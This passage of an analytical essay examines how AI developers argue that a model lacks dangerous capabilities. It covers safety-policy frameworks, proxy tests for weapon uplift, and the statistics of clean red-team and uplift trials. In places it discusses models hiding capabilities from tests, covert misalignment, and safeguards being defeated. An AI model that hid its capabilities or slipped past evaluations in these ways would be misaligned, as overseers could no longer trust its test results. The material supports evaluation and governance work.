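The last row sets a fixed baseline for measuring uplift. Suppose that novices succeed at a laboratory task 2 per cent of the time with the tools of 2023, and that each of five successive models adds three percentage points to the success rate. No model looks alarming compared with its predecessor, but the fifth raises the rate 15 points above the 2023 level. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline reveals this gradual rise. However, testers have to recreate the earlier conditions, for instance by finding volunteers who will work without any recent AI, and Anthropic concedes that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

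The developer then looks for the step that the model would make easier. Suppose that making and using a weapon takes four stages, and that a person with basic training who has completed the earlier stages has these chances of completing the next one: 50 per cent for planning, 40 per cent for obtaining materials, 2 per cent for production and 25 per cent for deployment. (The figures are invented. Real ones would come from expert judgment and be very uncertain.) The chance of completing all four is

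0.5 × 0.4 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.001

or one in 1,000. A model that made planning certain to succeed would only double this. A model that raised success at production from 2 to 20 per cent would multiply it by ten. Production is the bottleneck, so that is where the developer should concentrate its tests.

The same arithmetic can convert a threshold for the whole plan into a threshold for one stage. If the developer decides that an increase of 0.004 is significant, the overall chance of success must stay below 0.005. With the other stages unchanged, the chance of success at production must then stay below 0.005 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25), or 10 per cent. If the model also makes success at planning certain, the limit for production falls to 5 per cent. A developer that tests each stage separately and finds each result tolerable can therefore miss the combined effect of a model that helps a fair amount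 with several stages.

Tests of production have to be proxy tasks. An example OpenAI gives of Tier 2 help is accurate troubleshooting that a novice could otherwise get only from an expert, so testers could describe failed experiments on a harmless microbe and ask the model what went wrong. A more expensive test would be to give novices a laboratory and see whether those with the model finish more of the work than those without it.

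The most useful proxy for ruling out a capability is a task that every route to the weapon requires and that is easier than the whole. A model that can't do this task can't complete any of the routes. The developer learns much less if the model succeeds, because it may still fail at the harder parts. OpenAI notes that some of its tests can help rule out a threshold but can't establish that a model has reached it. Anthropic used the same reasoning in 2025 for its thresholds on automated AI research, which it considered ruled out for any model that could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

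Easy tests stop being useful as models improve. Once a model passes one, the developer needs a harder test closer to the real threshold, which will usually cost more and, for weapons, may be too dangerous to run.

### Fears that resist a threshold

For some risks, developers never define a proxy task. OpenAI points out that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so a company cannot easily specify which step a model would make easier. For harmful manipulation, such as influencing an election, OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. A developer that takes this view makes no inability claim about manipulation.

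Other thresholds are hard to word, such as the one in Anthropic's 2026 policy for AI that automates AI research. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by nine, a doubled year multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81.

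In April 2026 Anthropic had to clarify that its threshold referred to the speed of progress, not the productivity of researchers, which could double without doubling progress. In July it added that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The wording for weapons is also vague. In 2025 Anthropic was unsure how to choose a specific level for CBRN-3, and kept a confidential list of the capabilities that would lead it to add protections. Keeping the list secret is sensible, but outsiders cannot see exactly what the company has ruled out.

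### The four-part showing

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy contains the fullest written account of what a developer must show to treat a model as below a threshold. It required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo full testing. That meant either an improvement equivalent to at least four times the training computation, or six months of accumulated progress in getting more out of models. Because the comparison was with the last fully tested model, small steps added up. If each new model is a 1.5-fold improvement on the one before, the total improvement over the tested model is 3.4-fold by the third model and 5.1-fold by the fourth, so the fourth is the first to need a full assessment.

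The first part of the showing is *threat model mapping*. Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had identified the most likely and most consequential threats, and to argue that no threat it had left untested carried a substantial risk. No test of the model can establish the second claim, because it covers every threat the company had not thought of.

The second part, *evaluations*, required strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Anthropic also had to explain the test results and check that they reflected the model's ability and not a fault in the test. Suppose a model fails 30 troubleshooting tasks because the software never showed it the photographs of the cultures. A similar fault in the CV test would lower the tool's accuracy, so the provider would have a strong reason to find it. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the same fault produces the result the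 developer hoped for, so the developer must deliberately look for faults even when the result is favorable.

For *elicitation*, researchers had to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from the model with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's. They had to test a version without safety training, on the assumption that attackers might steal the model or get around that training.

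The fourth part was *forecasting*. Anthropic had to estimate informally how likely further training and better elicitation were to improve the results before the next round of full tests. This matters because the evidence comes from one moment, but the claim has to hold for months. Suppose a model scores 40 per cent on a proxy for which 60 per cent would be alarming. That result is reassuring if the developer expects a gain of 10 points before it tests again, but not if it expects 25, because the model could then cross the line between tests.

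All four parts have to succeed, so a long report on evaluations cannot compensate for a poor list of threats. If an assessor is 90 per cent confident in each part, and their doubts are independent, they should be only about 66 per cent (0.9⁴) confident in the whole.

Anthropic collected the evidence in a Capability Report, where it had to make an affirmative case that the model was still far enough from the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the argument succeeded. If they chose to release the model, they sent the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about the policy. Anthropic also promised to commission an outside review about once a year, but the review would cover only whether the company had followed its procedures. Anthropic therefore judged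 the evidence about its own product, as the makers of most self-assessed tools do under the AI Act.

### When the evidence is inconclusive

Tests can show that a model is below a threshold, show that it is above, or do neither. Under version 2.2's default rule, if Anthropic could not show that a model was below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had passed it. The company warned that there might be a long period in which a model was not demonstrably close to a threshold, but Anthropic still could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction.

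Whether such a rule is worthwhile depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *q* be the probability that the model has the capability, *L* the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. Treating the model as dangerous is the cheaper choice if

*q* × *L* > *C*

Suppose *q* is 1 per cent, *L* is $10 billion and *C* is $20 million. The expected harm is $100 million, five times the cost of preventing it, even though the model is probably harmless.

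The default rule also gives developers a reason to test well, because a company with poor tests has to adopt safeguards. If a company needed safeguards only after someone had proved that its model was dangerous, the company that tested least would have the fewest obligations.

The provider of the CV tool bears a similar burden, but it can test another 900 applications if a test on 100 is inconclusive. A developer trying to rule out a capability would learn more about a proxy task by repeating it 900 more times, but almost nothing about whether a better method exists.

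A developer that can't show that a model lacks one capability still has to show that it lacks a more demanding one, which is easier to rule out for the same model. If Anthropic treated a model as past the CBRN-3 threshold, it had to apply stronger safeguards and then confirm that the model didn't need the next level of safeguards as well. For biological weapons, the next threshold, CBRN-4, was the ability to help a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists approximate a world-class state weapons programme.

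This works as long as the next set of safeguards exists. In 2025 Anthropic had not yet specified the safeguards for CBRN-4. If it could not put the CBRN-3 safeguards or equally good temporary measures in place, its policy called for it to withdraw the model or delete its weights (the numbers that make up the model). It also had to pause the training of equally capable models until its security was adequate. *C* then exceeds $20 million and may include much of the company's business, which gives the people judging the evidence a strong reason to find it good enough.

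### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind assign the burden

OpenAI also uses thresholds, but relies more on judgment about the evidence as a whole. It sets performance levels on proxy tests in advance, and a model that reaches one may have crossed a threshold. It then considers other evidence, such as attacks by human experts, outside evaluations and the quality of the tests. It treats the result of one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, so a low score alone should not be taken to show that the model is below the threshold.

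As an example of its caution, OpenAI writes that it has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they were. Anthropic's 2025 policy required Anthropic to do the same, so an outsider could object if it didn't. The two companies may treat any given model the same way, but OpenAI has left itself more room to act differently next time.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The group makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the decision.

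*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from the same day, cites early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It also cites an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

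Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as it stood in late 2025, relied on early-warning tests with alert thresholds set low enough to trigger before a model reached one of the company's "critical capability levels". If a model triggered an alert, experts assessed how close it was to the level and what risk it posed. If it reached the level, the company reviewed a safety case before releasing it. The heaviest burden of argument therefore came after an alert. This is efficient if the alerts are sensitive enough, but if testers failed to elicit a model's full capabilities, it could stay below the threshold and never be assessed by the experts. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full argument even for a model with low scores, if it was notably more capable than the last one tested.

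### From ruling out a capability to arguing about risk

Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3 in February 2026 and made four minor revisions, reaching version 3.4 in July. The new policy still names thresholds, but a developer no longer has to start by showing whether a model has crossed them. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the developer's products or stealing its model.

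That is a different claim, because it takes safeguards into account. In the earlier example, suppose that unrestricted use of a model raises a person's chance of making and using a weapon from 0.001 to 0.01. The increase of 0.009 is more than twice the permitted 0.004, so the inability claim is false. Now suppose that safeguards stop 99 of every 100 people who try to get this help. The average chance becomes

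0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00109

which is only 9 per cent higher than without the model. A developer could reasonably argue that this is not a significant increase.

But the argument now depends on the 99 in 100 figure, and people can work on defeating safeguards just as they can work on eliciting a capability. If someone publishes a method that lets half of them through, the average rises to 0.0055, more than five times the original risk. The claim that nobody will find such a method is another claim about every method. Version 3 can support a release that the old inability claim would have ruled out, but part of what is hard to show is now about the safeguards instead of the model.

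Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its models' capabilities and safeguards, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. In the August *Risk Report* (2026), the section on *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, rests on eight main claims. The first, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is close to an inability claim. Another is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. Ruling out a capability previously decided which safeguards applied, but it is now one premise in a longer argument.

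### Anthropic's reasons

One of Anthropic's two main reasons for the change is that tests are hard to choose in advance. It had a similar problem with safeguards, where it found fixed lists of controls too rigid. Two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic had also reported that ruling out its first threshold for automated AI research was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A rule that depends on whether a company has ruled something out works poorly when the answer rests on judgments that others could dispute.

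The other reason, Anthropic argues, is that the total risk from AI depends on every developer, so if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development. It therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them. In other cases, it says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

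These reasons support different parts of the change. The trouble with tests is a good argument for replacing fixed evaluations with a fuller case, but it doesn't justify letting a company continue if it fails to make that case. The argument about competitors is a reason to let it continue, but it would apply just as well if the tests were perfect. A developer could accept the first reason and still keep a firm rule against releasing a model without a convincing argument for its safety.

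The old commitment also had an exception, set out in a footnote in version 2.2, that allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post giving an insider's personal views, predicts that some people will be upset at the loss of "hard commitments", but also notes that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

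### Holding a developer to its judgment

The critics reply that outsiders can check a firm rule more easily than a judgment about overall risk. Under version 2.2, outsiders could ask whether the company had made the required showing and, if not, whether the stronger safeguards were in place. A company that has to explain why it considers a risk acceptable can nearly always produce an explanation.

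The August Risk Report expresses probabilities in words that readers can interpret very differently. Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely", and that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. One reader might take these to mean 1 per cent and 80 per cent, which leaves a risk of 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.2 per cent. Another might take them to mean 5 per cent and 60 per cent, which leaves 0.05 × 0.4, or 2 per cent. Both readers can accept the whole argument, yet their estimates of the risk differ tenfold. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

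GovAI values the new reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, though, it would rather a company be honest about its constraints than maintain commitments it will not follow.

The critics are right that the new policy is harder to enforce, though the old one was less firm than it looks. Under it, the same two executives decided whether the showing was good enough, using words such as "compelling" and "sufficiently". The bigger loss is that version 2.2 specified what had to happen if the safeguards were inadequate, up to withdrawing the model, whereas version 3 mostly requires the company to explain its decision. A developer could make such explanations easier to check by stating in advance what would prove them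 wrong. Similarly, under OpenAI's governance framework, when the company accepts a risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold.

Outside review could also help, but Anthropic has to obtain it only in limited circumstances. One is when a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, which it has found hard to define. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in the company.

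Anthropic's policy says that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate. In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed laws requiring risk assessments, testing and audits (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Amodei also wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with employee-like access, and reports that Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators may see evidence that the public cannot, but under Anthropic's July policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether that evidence is good enough.

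## What a run without a dangerous result proves

A developer usually hopes to present a clean result, in which the model failed every trial. Suppose the developer in the weapon example gives its model 300 troubleshooting tasks on a harmless microbe, and the model fails them all. The observed success rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 trials has about a three-in-four chance of failing all 300.

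### The highest success rate that fits

Let *p* be the model's chance of success on any one trial. If the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the chances in another, the model fails all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out every *p* that would produce a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest *p* that remains satisfies

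(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If 300 trials produce no dangerous result, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of such results is 0.99 per cent. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound for *n* trials is roughly 3/*n*, which doctors know as the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 discussion in which Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned against treating zero observed events as proof of safety. A surgeon who has done an operation 30 times without a death can rule out only death rates above about 10 per cent.

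A success rate of 1 per cent is worrying if people can keep trying. At that rate, 100 independent attempts have about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one success. To be 95 per cent confident that 100 attempts would have at most a 5 per cent chance of any success, the developer needs about 5,840 trials without a success, or about 58 for every attempt it expects. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, it needs about 300,000.

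Repeated attempts are most useful to someone who can recognise a success. An attacker who asks for software exploits can run each one to see whether it works, but a novice with 100 sets of laboratory instructions, only one of them correct, may not know which to follow.

The provider of the CV tool needed only 1,000 applications to support its claim. The observed accuracy was five points above the declared 90 per cent, so the claim would hold even if the estimate were wrong by more than a percentage point. A thousand trials of a model without a dangerous result give an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the rate of such results, which is more precise than the CV test's estimate. But if a rate of 1 in 100,000 matters, that bound is still 300 times too high.

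One clean run rules out only success rates above 95 per cent. To measure how often a single run misses damage, Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, had nine models carry out tasks in a simulated company's database, repeated each task between 8 and 32 times, and checked the database afterwards for damage such as wrongly deleted records. In the development phase, 13 combinations of model and task caused damage at least once, but a single run of one of these caused none 80 per cent of the time. The most capable model caused damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs, so a single run would have missed it 84 per cent of the time.

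### One method or all of them

Three hundred trials with one method bound the success rate of that method alone. If the developer instead tries 300 methods once each, drawn at random from a long list, the bound applies to the average success rate over the list. If only one method in 10,000 works, 300 random draws will miss it 97 per cent of the time. The 1 per cent bound on the average is then correct, but the inability claim is still false.

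Red-teaming means deliberately trying to get harmful results from a model. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result on one set of prompts places no limit on what happens with a different set, unless the evaluator has a reason to think the two are alike. The CV provider has such a reason if it samples real applications. A developer cannot sample the methods that attackers will use next year, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of the methods they use now. Running more trials of the same kind doesn't help with this problem, although better elicitation may.

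### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

An assessor rarely starts from nothing. Other evidence, such as the results of earlier models, will already have suggested how likely the new one is to be dangerous, and the assessor wants to know how much a clean result should change that opinion. Kaur uses a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is safe. If a dangerous model succeeds on a trial with probability *d* and a safe one with probability *s*, then for *n* failures

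likelihood ratio = ((1 − *d*) / (1 − *s*))ⁿ

The assessor multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 reduces them to a tenth.

Kaur mostly compares a dangerous model with a safe one that succeeds half as often. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If *d* is 1 per cent, the ratio for a clean result on that many prompts is 0.073, and an assessor who began at even odds should lower the probability that the model is dangerous to about 7 per cent. If *d* is 0.1 per cent, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability should fall only to about 44 per cent.

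If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, an assessor who starts at even odds should release the model only if the ratio is 0.01 or lower. Kaur calculated how many clean trials it takes to reach that ratio, and how many it takes just to halve the odds that the model is dangerous.

| Success rate of a dangerous model | Clean trials to halve the odds | Clean trials to divide the odds by 100 |
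|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 921,028 |

Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* of a test as the most that one result can shift the odds within a fixed budget of trials, and takes 100,000 independent trials as the largest feasible budget. With that many, a clean result can halve the odds only if *d* is above about 1 in 72,000, and can divide them by 100 only if *d* is above about 1 in 11,000. A developer can calculate in advance how many trials it needs if *d* is above the relevant rate, but if *d* is lower, no feasible test is enough, however varied the prompts. Kaur argues that when a danger's rate is too low to test, developers should stop building bigger benchmarks and rely on other evidence, but does not claim that this applies to biological weapons, because the rates are largely unmeasured.

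The line's position depends on Kaur's assumptions. A computer can easily mark 100,000 answers, and perhaps many more, but a developer that needs an expert to read each one may struggle to get through 1,000. Comparing the model with a safe one that succeeds half as often also increases the number of trials needed. If a safe model never succeeds, *s* is zero, the ratio becomes (1 − *d*)ⁿ, and the developer needs only about half as many trials.

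The developer can also change what it counts as a success. Suppose a dangerous model produces complete, correct instructions for making a weapon once in 10,000 attempts, but gets the hardest single step right once in 50. At the 5 per cent standard, the developer would need about 30,000 trials without a success to rule out the first rate, and about 150 to rule out the second. The developer should therefore score the hardest step, as long as nobody can make the weapon without it.

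Kaur also compares a clean result with a single success. With 520 prompts, the clean result is the stronger evidence if *d* is above about 0.13 per cent, and the single success is stronger if *d* is lower. At a *d* of 1 per cent, one success in 520 is even mild evidence that the model is safe, because a dangerous model would succeed about five times on average and a safe one between two and three. This reasoning suits a claim about a rate, but not an inability claim, which a single reproducible success refutes.

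### Tests that separate dangerous models from safe ones

A trial can be a single prompt or a whole campaign, in which an expert spends a week trying to get dangerous help from the model. For a campaign, *d* in the formula is the chance that it succeeds against a dangerous model, and *s* is the chance that it appears to succeed against a safe one.

Kaur uses invented rates to show how much this can matter. If *d* is 90 per cent and *s* is 10 per cent, one failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. A benchmark on which dangerous models succeed once in 1,000 prompts and safe ones half as often would need about 4,400 failed prompts to give equally strong evidence. If *d* stays the same but *s* is 85 per cent, perhaps because the graders count textbook facts as dangerous help, the ratio for one failed campaign is 0.1/0.15, or two thirds. Five failures together are then weaker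 evidence than one was in the first case. A high rate of successful attacks does not by itself make a test informative, because if *d* and *s* are equal, the result is worthless even when both are 90 per cent.

A test that safe models often pass can still be useful if dangerous models almost never fail it. Suppose that 99.9 per cent of dangerous models can do a basic laboratory calculation and so can 85 per cent of safe ones. A safe model is then 150 times as likely to fail as a dangerous one (0.15/0.001), so a failure is very strong evidence of safety. Easy tasks that every route to a weapon requires are therefore very good at ruling out a capability.

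To estimate *d*, the developer needs a *positive control*, a model that it knows has the capability. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish how often their tests detect the capability. The estimate will also be uncertain. If campaigns succeed in 18 of 20 attempts on the control, the Wilson interval for *d* runs from about 70 to 97 per cent. With *s* at 10 per cent and *d* at 70 per cent, a failed campaign would reduce the odds that the model has the capability by a factor of three instead of nine. The estimate of *d* will be too high if the new model hides the capability and the control does not. Estimating *s* is harder because it requires models that the developer is sure are safe.

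If an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the reply to the last, the whole campaign counts as one trial. A second trial requires someone else to start again without the first expert's notes. Kaur thinks counting the 100 prompts as separate trials is the most likely abuse of the method.

### Fixing a limit and stopping early

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats an inability claim as a *one-sided test*. The evaluator sets a limit on the success rate, assumes that the model is at or above it, and rejects that assumption only if it would make the observed results very unlikely. With a limit of 1 per cent and the usual 5 per cent significance level, 299 trials without a success are enough to reject it. An exact calculation also allows one success in 473 trials or two in 628.

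The extra trials are often worth running. A model with a true success rate of 0.1 per cent is well under the limit, but about a quarter of the time it will succeed at least once in 299 trials and so fail a test that allows no successes. It passes the 473-trial version 92 per cent of the time. A test's *power* is its chance of correctly passing such a model.

Some tests have too few trials to support the claim made from them, even if every trial is clean. In a test of 50 trials, a model exactly at the 1 per cent limit would produce a clean result 61 per cent of the time, so a clean result cannot meet the 5 per cent standard. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones had too little power for the limits implied by the accompanying policy claims. Readers often cannot check this themselves. In a preliminary review of nine public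 documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate for which the developer had given the exact numbers of harmful results and trials.

Testing for several dangers requires more clean trials for each one. If a model is exactly at the limit for ten capabilities and the tests are independent, ten tests at the 5 per cent standard will wrongly clear at least one capability 40 per cent of the time. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. Each test must then meet a 0.5 per cent standard, which takes 528 clean trials instead of 299.

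An evaluator can save some trials by using the *sequential probability ratio test*, which updates the likelihood ratio after each trial and stops once it is extreme enough. Suppose a dangerous model succeeds 1 per cent of the time and a safe one 0.1 per cent. Every failure multiplies the ratio by 0.991 and every success multiplies it by 10. The evaluator declares the model safe if the ratio falls to 1/19 and dangerous if it reaches 19, which keeps the risk of each kind of mistake at about 5 per cent.

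With no successes, the test ends after 326 trials. One success adds about 254 trials, and two in the first 180 trials end the test with the model judged dangerous. For a safe model, the test takes roughly 400 trials on average, while a fixed-length test with error rates at least as low takes 628. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the saving at up to 40 per cent when the model lacks the capability. This helps, but a developer that needed 300,000 trials would still need well over 100,000.

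An evaluator who uses an ordinary confidence bound must choose the stopping rule in advance. Checking the bound after every trial and stopping as soon as the result looks good will produce a wrong conclusion more often than the stated 5 per cent. *Anytime-valid* methods avoid this because their guarantee holds whenever the evaluator stops. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops one for the chance that the next session with an AI system will reveal a kind of failure testers have not seen before.

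Li and colleagues build on the Good-Turing estimate, an old method that uses the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once to estimate the chance of seeing a new kind. If 12 kinds of failure each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, the chance that the next session produces a new kind is about 12 in 1,000. Their method gives an upper bound on this chance that a developer can check as often as it likes, and on records of real coding sessions the bound was tighter than the standard one. The method assumes that test sessions resemble real use or differ from it in a known way. That assumption is reasonable for a coding assistant with ordinary users, but much less so for a model that a few people are trying to misuse.

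*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes an audit in which the auditor chooses each new case based on earlier results, as a real attacker would. The audit tests the claim that the system has no failure mode below a set level of performance against the claim that the auditor has a strategy that will find one. It sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. Passing the audit certifies the system as robust only if the auditor is powerful enough to find the failures that exist, which a clean audit alone does not establish.

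### Trials with people

Automated tasks leave out the person who would use the model. In an uplift trial, one group of novices attempts a harmless laboratory task with the model and another group uses ordinary tools. Suppose that 5 of 20 novices finish the task with the model and 2 of 20 without it. Luck could easily produce this gap, so the researchers would find "no significant difference". But a 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from about −9 to +38 percentage points, so the model may be useless or may more than quadruple the success rate.

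A trial this small would miss a true doubling, from 10 to 20 per cent, about nine times in ten. If "no significant difference" counted as a finding of safety, a developer could make that result more likely by recruiting fewer people.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends *equivalence testing* instead. Researchers decide beforehand how large a difference they would accept as harmless, and claim safety only if the data rule out anything larger. The usual version checks that the difference is neither too high nor too low, although only the upper limit matters for safety. With a limit of 10 points, the trial of 40 people would have failed the test, because its results are consistent with differences several times larger.

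Passing takes many more people. If the true success rate is 10 per cent in both groups, the researchers need about 195 people per group to have a 95 per cent chance of passing with a limit of 10 percentage points. With a limit of 5 percentage points, they need about 780 per group.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want trials to have at least 95 per cent power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Their example of such an effect is a fivefold increase in performance. If the success rate without the model is 10 per cent, detecting a fivefold increase takes only about 28 people per group, but a trial that size would miss a threefold increase about half the time. A threefold increase at each of two stages of a plan makes the whole plan nine times as likely to succeed, so fivefold seems too high a threshold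 for a single stage.

They advise against strict corrections for multiple tests. An ordinary uplift trial starts from the assumption that the model gives no help, so a Bonferroni correction makes danger harder to find. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi start from the assumption that the capability is present, so the same correction makes it harder to declare the model safe. Avoiding the correction in the first case and applying it in the second both make a false finding of safety less likely.

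### When trials share a cause

All these calculations are too optimistic if the trials are not independent. Many benchmarks contain groups of prompts that are rewordings of one another, and a model that fails one will probably fail the rest. A standard correction divides the number of trials by the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average group size and *ρ* measures how alike results within a group are, from 0 to 1. If the 300 tasks in the first example consist of 12 groups of 25, and *ρ* is 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 300 trials then count as about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 per cent to about 3.3 per cent. Kaur cautions that putting this smaller number into the formula for the bound gives only a rough guide.

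Repeating a task has a similar effect. Khurdi estimated a *ρ* of about 0.21 for damage across 100 combinations of model and task. If that figure held elsewhere, 40 tasks run eight times each would be worth about 129 independent trials, not 320. Repetition is still worthwhile because Khurdi's single runs missed so much, but new tasks would add more.

Reports can make the problem hard to see. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The figure is a rate per prompt, and the card does not give enough information to calculate the rate per response, which matters more to people who receive the responses.

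A cause shared by every trial is a worse problem than similar prompts. Suppose some feature of the set-up makes every attempt succeed in one campaign out of ten, and every attempt fails in the other nine. Tests that use a fresh set-up each time will measure a success rate of 10 per cent. If a task has two steps, an evaluator who assumes the steps are independent will estimate the chance of completing both at the first try as 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, when it is really 10 per cent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to show that a bound on the average success rate is not enough. Its own guarantees hold only if the chance of success stays within the tested rate whatever has already happened in the campaign. An agent that learns from its mistakes could break that condition.

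Even when the condition holds, what a run without a dangerous result proves depends on what happens to the agent when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a 2024 evaluation in which Phuong and colleagues divided a task for AI agents into four steps and tested each step ten times from a prepared starting point. Two Gemini models failed all 40 trials. If the success rate were the same at every step, 40 failures would show with 97.5 per cent confidence that it was no higher than about 8.8 per cent.

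Suppose the agent may make many attempts, and the evaluator will accept a 1 per cent chance that it completes the task. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the evaluator can allow at least 169 attempts on the evidence of the 40 failures, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total. At an 8.8 per cent chance of success per attempt, the chance of that is about 0.8 per cent after ten attempts and above 1 per cent after eleven, so the evaluator can allow only ten on the same evidence. The lower limit seems safer for an agent that can save its files, and for a person who still has usable materials after a later step goes wrong.

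### The same limits in flight software

Flight-control software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system whose chance of failure on a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. A system at that limit would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed. Observing one failure would take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and a single failure would still give only a poor estimate of the failure rate.

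Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also looked for alternatives to the testing. One is to fix bugs as they are found and use the falling failure rate to predict how reliable the program will become. They applied this method to data from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure rate had dropped steeply as programmers removed the first six bugs. They projected that the program would reach the required reliability after 23 bugs were removed, but that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years because the remaining bugs would so rarely cause a failure.

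The other way is redundancy. If three hardware parts each fail once in 1,000 missions and fail independently, all three will fail together only once in a billion missions. Engineers can confirm a failure rate of one in 1,000 by testing each part, so they can support the one-in-a-billion figure. The same calculation for three separately written programs requires that the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli found no good reason to assume this, and testing the assumption at such low failure rates would take as long as testing the whole system.

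A developer faces the same difficulty if it multiplies the failure rates of several safeguards, or treats several red teams as independent when they all use the same techniques. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered whether engineers could close the gap by combining tests with other evidence, such as good engineering practice and models of a system's structure. They concluded that this can support stronger claims than testing alone, but still falls well short of establishing a failure rate of one in a billion.

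## Finding out what a model can do

A clean result puts an upper limit on the success rate of only the methods the testers tried. Other people may have better methods, and a model that fails a task may succeed with a clearer prompt, more time or the right tools. A claim that a model can't do something is therefore only as reliable as the elicitation behind it, which is why Anthropic made elicitation one of the four parts of its 2025 showing.

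### Why a failed test may reflect the testers

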